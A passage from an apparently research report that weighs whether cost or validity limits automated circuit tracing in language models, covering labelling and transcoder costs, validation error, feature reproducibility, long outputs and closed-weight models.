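| Checking 100 graphs by hand | – | $5,000–$10,000 |
| Total | About $51,000–$101,000 | About $6,400–$12,000 |

When people label the graphs, their time makes up at least 97% of the total. Labeling takes 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or roughly six months to a year of full-time work for one person. This is a low estimate because it assumes nobody needs to check the first person's groups.

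With automatic labels, validation (the causal tests and the hand check) accounts for about 89% of the cost. Free labels would save at most another 5%, while halving the time needed to check a graph would save around 40%. A researcher who skipped the hand check could finish for less than $2,000, or less than $1,400 with a published transcoder, but would not know how often the labels were wrong.

The causal tests would take much less compute for a known mechanism. On the capitals questions, 35 suppression runs per prompt would replace the 420 tests, and each run would need only the next token instead of a whole continuation. The hand check would then be nearly all of the validation work.

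### Whether cost or validity is the main barrier

Several of these researchers see human labour as the main obstacle. Birardi argues that manual analysis becomes less feasible as models grow, and Patel and colleagues expect further easy gains from automation. The reduction in labelling work supports them. Counting the middle step in 100 capitals questions by hand would have taken 100 to 200 hours, whereas the pipeline labelled those graphs for about $5. For a question like this, where the researcher knows what to look for and can test it by suppressing one group, labour was probably the main barrier, and automation has largely removed it.

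Cheaper labels alone would not make the estimates accurate. On addition prompts, the pipeline's labels almost never named an arithmetic step, so running it on 10,000 additions instead of 200 would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure.

Patel and colleagues think better instructions for describing and grouping features could fix this. That may well work for addition, where the right labels are known from earlier research. For a mechanism nobody has described before, the researcher would have no known labels to compare against, and the pipeline's scores would not reveal the problem, since they were high on arithmetic despite it.

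Better labels also would not correct errors in the underlying graph. Ameisen and colleagues disabled every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with those the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is good enough to find promising connections, but many individual connections could still be wrong. In related tests, predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention and much worse many layers later, so long paths are harder to confirm than short ones.

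Using a larger transcoder may not help. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained dictionaries of different sizes from different random starts and looked for features that reappeared. Those features accounted for 29.6% of all feature activity in dictionaries of about 32,000 features, but only 13.7% in dictionaries of a million. The larger dictionaries contained more reproducible features, 22,000 compared with 9,800, but a feature picked in proportion to its activity would be less likely to be one of them.

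For short prompts in small open models, the evidence suggests that validity is a bigger barrier to routine counting than the resources it requires. A count takes fewer resources than many routine experiments, yet large counts with measured error rates are still missing. The two barriers are connected because the best way to check automatic labels is still to have a person review them, which takes time.

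### Larger models, long outputs and closed models

Cost is still a serious obstacle for large models. At $3 per H100-hour, training the transcoder for Gemma 2 9B would cost about $11,500. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, six times as many as in the 9B estimate, and was trained on about 16 billion tokens, more than five times as many. Even if the two models had the same number of layers and vector length, training the Haiku transcoder would take over 120,000 H100-hours, or about $370,000.

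Tracing neurons avoids this expense. Shabalin and Piotrowski used neurons to find a circuit for expressions of distress in Gemma 3 27B, which took about 3 hours on an H200, a newer version of the H100. At that rate, finding a thousand circuits would take 3,000 GPU-hours, or $9,000 at the same price, not including the cost of checking them.

Failures on difficult inputs could also bias a count in a large model. Kervadec and colleagues discarded passages that ran out of memory or produced invalid numbers, leaving as few as 4,250 of 5,000 passages for some models. If longer passages failed more often, the remaining passages would not represent the original set. They also found that the model needed a larger part of its network when less certain of the next word. A fixed limit on graph size would therefore remove more of the relevant computation on uncertain predictions, and a detector would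 probably miss more mechanisms on those predictions.

Each graph explains only one token, so a 500-token reply needs 500 graphs, which would cost $25 to $300 to label. For 1,000 replies, labelling would cost $25,000 to $300,000, and tracing would take at least 8,300 GPU-hours, not counting the extra time for later tokens, which have longer contexts. A researcher could instead trace one random token from each reply, which would need only 1,000 graphs. This would estimate the share of tokens on which a mechanism is active, but not the share of replies in which it is active at least once.

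Nobody has shown that the current tools would work at that length. Birardi has medium confidence in probe prompting on short factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, and low confidence that it would work on long written reasoning or larger models without changes.

Closed models are a problem even for researchers with enough money, because all of these methods read a model's internal activations and most also use its weights, while customers normally see only the model's text. The 2026 studies by Kervadec and colleagues, Shabalin and Piotrowski, and Franco and colleagues all used models with public weights. Draye and colleagues note that companies such as Anthropic also keep their transcoder software private. The library by Draye and colleagues gives outsiders a replacement for that software, but they would still need Anthropic's help to repeat the company's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku.
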